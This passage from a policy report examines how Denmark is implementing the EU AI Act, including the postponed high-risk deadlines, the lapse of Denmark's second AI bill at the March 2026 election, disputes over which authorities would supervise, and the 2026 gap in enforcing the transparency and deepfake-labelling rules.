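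Parliament and the Council of the EU replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates, which the Council set out in *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* (2026).

| Requirement | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
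| At least one AI regulatory sandbox in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Denmark got the delay of at least a year that it had asked for, with sixteen extra months for stand-alone systems and twelve for products. The fixed dates are also closer to Denmark's proposal to change the dates in the AI Act than to the Commission's original plan. Companies now have a firm deadline, but the same problem could return if the standards are late again.

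Some of the other changes were in line with what Denmark wanted, including lighter requirements for certain categories of business. Others did not appear in its October paper. Besides the new ban on AI-generated intimate content, the law makes it easier to process personal data to detect bias and gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

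Denmark had asked for flexible sandbox rules that would not overburden the authorities running the sandboxes. The Commission adopted detailed rules on 10 November 2026, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026). The Danish scheme will have to meet these rules to serve as the national sandbox that the AI Act requires.

Denmark was less successful in a dispute over AI in products. During the negotiations, some wanted to move groups of products out of the AI Act's direct requirements and leave them to the laws for each sector. *Simplification Without Deregulation*, a joint paper by Denmark, Slovenia and Spain, objected that this would remove protection instead of simplifying the rules. It gave the example of the EU's machinery regulation, which requires manufacturers to keep a register of complaints but has no rules on the data used to train an AI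 system. Standards bodies would also have to start again in each sector, which could cause more of the delays that the omnibus was meant to solve.

The joint paper is in tension with Denmark's earlier proposals. The three governments listed registration in the EU database among the protections that would disappear, although in October 2025 Denmark had suggested abolishing that duty. They also defended the rules on quality management and monitoring after sale, from which Denmark had wanted to exempt small firms.

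The final law exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act and lets the Commission add AI requirements under the machinery regulation instead. For medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission can limit the AI Act only where the sector's own law has similar AI requirements. This is closer to the targeted changes that Denmark, Slovenia and Spain had said they could support.

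## The second bill and the gap in supervision in 2026

On 16 September 2025, four months after the Folketing passed the 2025 Act, the government opened a consultation on a draft bill to replace it, called AI-loven. Stage Olsen (2025), in *Orientering om høring over udkast til lovforslag*, told parliament that she wanted one clear legal framework for the whole AI Act. The second bill would repeal the 2025 Act, carry over its rules on prohibited practices and add rules on high-risk systems and transparency.

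According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's consultation letter, *Høring over udkast til forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025), the new law was to take effect on 2 August 2026. At the time, most of the AI Act's remaining rules were due to apply from the same day.

### What the bill would have changed

The bill was largely the same in substance as the 2025 Act, according to Chambers. The main difference was its wider scope. Besides enforcing the bans, the authorities could have checked whether a recruitment system had the required documentation, or whether a chatbot's users were told that it was AI.

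The September draft also gave the authorities new powers to investigate under a hidden identity and to order the owner of a website or app to change or remove unlawful content or add a warning. Both powers come from the EU's market surveillance regulation, which lets inspectors obtain products under a cover identity and, if there is a serious risk and nothing else works, demand changes to online content.

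Section 17 of the draft dealt with companies that classify a high-risk system as something else to avoid the requirements. The AI Act lets providers first assess for themselves whether a system is high-risk, so a company that sells software for sorting job applications can conclude that its product only performs a narrow, preparatory task and is therefore not high-risk. Unless an authority checks that conclusion, the company avoids most of the requirements.

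The AI Act prescribes fines for providers that misclassify a system to get around the rules. Danske Regioner (2025), the association of the regions that run Denmark's hospitals, asked what it would take to prove such evasion, and what would happen to a public body that had misclassified a system in good faith. The Act answers the second question in part, since an honest mistake is not evasion, though the two may be hard to tell apart.

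### Who would supervise high-risk systems

The bill proposed supervision by sector. The Agency for Digital Government would coordinate the work, and the Court Administration would remain responsible for the courts' use of AI. Chambers names only these two authorities in its account of the proposal.

The AI Act itself provides a starting point for several other areas:

- For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys, the authority that checks the product normally also checks the AI.
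- For high-risk systems that banks use in their financial services, it is normally the financial regulator.
- For law enforcement, migration and the courts, it must be a data protection authority or a body that meets similar standards of independence. Denmark's justice opt-out removes part of this area.

This leaves governments free to choose who supervises AI in areas such as schools, hiring and public benefits. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, pointed out in its *Høringssvar om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025) that the September draft did not settle who would supervise the high-risk uses in Annex III, or even how many authorities there would be. It warned that this could lead to inconsistent practice and uncertainty in the municipalities, which run schools, job centres and much of the benefits system.

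KL wanted the Agency for Digital Government to supervise everything that municipalities do under the AI Act. It argued that a single supervisor would interpret the rules consistently and could give practical advice. It also said that legal uncertainty had already slowed several municipal AI projects. ATP, which runs a compulsory pension scheme, had made a similar request in the first consultation. In comments published by Folketinget, it asked the government to make one authority, or only a few, responsible for the systems in Annex III.

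A single supervisor would be simpler for the municipalities, but not necessarily for their suppliers. A company that sells the same recruitment tool to a municipality and a supermarket chain could end up with two supervisors. KL's proposal also depends on an agency that belongs to a ministry and would both advise and inspect public bodies, the arrangement that critics of the first bill had worried about. Under the sector model, each authority knows its field, but a municipality that uses AI in schools, job centres and care homes might have to deal with several authorities.

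The banks had asked for clarity much earlier, in the first consultation. In *Høring om lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordning om kunstig intelligens* (2024), the banks' association, Finans Danmark, asked whether the government would designate the financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, and when it would decide. The association also asked how inspection visits would work, whether the regulator's existing powers would change, and whether companies could be treated differently depending on which authority recommended a fine.

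Digitaliseringsministeriet left comments on high-risk systems unanswered in its consultation memo. By default, the AI Act would have Finanstilsynet, the financial regulator, supervise the banks' high-risk systems. That only partly settles which authority the banks should ask first, because a credit-scoring system also processes personal data. The Data Protection Agency would therefore still have a say, and the Agency for Digital Government would coordinate.

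### The regions' objections

Danske Regioner supported the draft overall but thought it focused too much on Denmark. Hospitals buy many of their AI systems from abroad, and the association could not see how a Danish authority would test such a system or get access to its code. The draft described no cooperation with authorities in other countries. This objection is weaker than it looks, because EU law already obliges market surveillance authorities to help each other and share information about unlawful products, so a Danish statute does not have to repeat those rules. However, a small Danish authority might not get a quick answer from abroad.

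The association also asked whether a Danish authority could use its power over online content to forbid Facebook or Telegram from showing material from someone outside the EU, and how far back along a chain of links responsibility went.

Its legal concerns were about fairness. The draft let authorities close cases with fixed-penalty notices, which some companies might accept just to end the case. If the authority then treated those settlements as precedents, a company that took its case to court would face a practice that no judge had approved. The regions also wanted clearer limits on hidden identities and on investigations without a court order, and a way for companies to claim compensation if an authority's suspicion proved wrong.

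Money was a separate dispute. The ministry considered that the bill would cost municipalities and regions nothing, because it only supplemented an EU regulation that already applied. In a second response, on costs, Danske Regioner (2025) replied that the state's own rules on compensating local government also cover EU regulations that apply directly. It listed the work it expected hospitals to have:

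- writing AI Act requirements into contracts and checking suppliers' documents
- assessing the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights
- keeping an internal register of AI systems, with their versions and risk categories
- reviewing logs and reporting serious incidents
- training staff and telling patients when they are dealing with AI

The regions could not estimate the cost, partly because important EU guidance and standards were missing. KL also asked for compensation. It was still unsettled who should pay for these duties, although the ministry was right that they came from the EU and not from its bill.

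### The election and the new ministry

The government's legislative programme, which Digitaliseringsministeriet published in autumn 2025, scheduled the bill for the second half of February 2026. *Status for lovforslag mv. 2025/26* (2026), which Statsministeriet (the prime minister's office) updated on 3 February, showed the bill still on schedule. The government introduced it before the election, and the Folketing was due to take it up on 17 March.

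But in late February the prime minister called a general election for 24 March, which halted work on the bill. Under section 41 of the Danish constitution, every bill that the Folketing has not finally passed lapses at an election. Chambers describes the legislative process as "paused", which understates the effect, since a new government has to introduce the bill again and the three readings start from the beginning.

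The second bill followed almost the same timetable as the first, with a consultation in the autumn and introduction in late February. The first bill had been adopted in May 2025, and adoption in May 2026 would again have been early enough for an August start. But Denmark had to hold a general election within four years of the last one, in November 2022, and the prime minister could call it at any time before then. The government therefore knew that a bill introduced in late February might lapse that spring.

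Stage Olsen left the government on 3 June. Her ministry ceased to be a separate department, and digital affairs moved into a larger Ministry of Research, Education and Digitalisation under Christina Egelund, who also belongs to the Moderates. Stage Olsen criticised the merger. It left Egelund to decide what to do with the bill, which had already lapsed more than two months earlier.

### Transparency rules without a supervisor

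The AI Act's transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. Chatbots must make clear that they are AI, and companies and authorities must label deepfakes, which are realistic images, sound or video generated or manipulated by AI. The ministry confirmed that it had not decided which Danish authorities would supervise these rules, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), which cited the news agency Ritzau.

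The gap in supervision was partial, because the three authorities named in 2025 kept their powers over prohibited practices. The EU had also postponed the high-risk rules. Without that delay, Denmark would also have lacked supervisors for most high-risk systems.

| Rules | In force in August 2026? | Danish supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, letters (a) to (g) | Yes | Three authorities, under the 2025 Act |
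| Transparency | Yes | None |
| High-risk systems | No, postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | None yet |

The 2025 Act gives the Agency for Digital Government no authority over the rule that deepfakes must be labelled. Suppose a private clinic publishes an AI-generated video in which a well-known doctor appears to recommend its treatment, without saying that the video is artificial. A patient who recognises it as a fake could write to the agency, but the agency could not demand information from the clinic or order it to add a label.

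A court could not fine the clinic for the missing label either. The AI Act allows fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the transparency rules, but the penalties in the 2025 Act cover only the bans and companies' duties towards the supervisors. Besides naming an authority, Denmark therefore needed a law that gave the authority powers and made breaches punishable.

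Other laws might still help. If the doctor had not agreed to the video, the Data Protection Agency could look into the use of the doctor's face and voice. Denmark's Consumer Ombudsman can act against misleading advertising, and in a serious case the video might fall under the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation. But each of these requires more than a missing label. If the doctor had consented and the treatment worked as advertised, the clinic would still have broken the labelling rule, and the patient would have nowhere to complain.

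Johan Busse, who chairs the Data Ethics Council, said in August that a citizen who discovered an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain, even though the rules "are not symbolic" and companies and authorities had to follow them.

The Confederation of Danish Industry was also critical, for a different reason. Andreas Holbak Espersen, its director for the digital industry, told Ritzau that companies could not put off compliance until the "coming parliamentary year" and should therefore be able to expect an authority that could administer the rules and, above all, advise on them. Without such an authority, companies cannot get an official answer when they are unsure how to label a video.

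The ministry answered that work to designate the authorities was under way and that it expected to reintroduce the bill "as soon as possible in the coming parliamentary year". That year began on 6 October, so the gap would last at least two months.

The six-month gap in enforcing the bans in 2025 had followed from the AI Act's own dates. In 2026 the delay was Denmark's own.

In September the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first checks on prohibited AI practices, including in telemarketing. Inspectors can act if a telemarketing company uses AI to read its employees' emotions, but the 2025 Act gives them no power to intervene if the company lets an AI voice call customers without telling them that it is AI.

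### The bill's status in late 2026

It is unclear whether the government has reintroduced the bill since the ministry gave that answer in August. The 2025 Act took ten weeks from introduction to adoption. At that pace, even a bill introduced on the first day of the new parliamentary year would not have passed until mid-December.

The government also has reasons to revise the text first. The September 2025 draft was based on the high-risk rules applying from August 2026, but the EU has since changed those dates and added a new ban on AI-generated sexual content. The transparency rules need a supervisor now, a year before the first high-risk rules apply. A short amendment to the 2025 Act could deal with transparency separately, but in its August answer the ministry mentioned only bringing back the whole bill.

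Two other Danish proposals on AI have moved forward and are easily confused with the second bill. The first concerns public bodies' use of personal data to develop and use AI systems. The previous government had planned to introduce it in the second half of March. The agency sent out a new draft on 14 September, with comments due by 12 October, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026). The Data Protection Agency said it would examine what had changed since an earlier consultation, according to Telecompaper's *Denmark publishes draft bill on use of AI by public organisations*. If a hospital wanted to train a system on patient records, this proposal would concern its use of the records, while the second bill would decide who checks whether the system complies with the AI Act.

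The other proposal, from culture minister Zenia Stampe, is meant to protect people's right to their own body and voice. She wants technology companies to remove unlawful deepfakes quickly and hopes the law can take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The doctor in the clinic's video might be able to use the proposed law to have the video taken down, but it would not give the patient an authority to complain to about the missing label.
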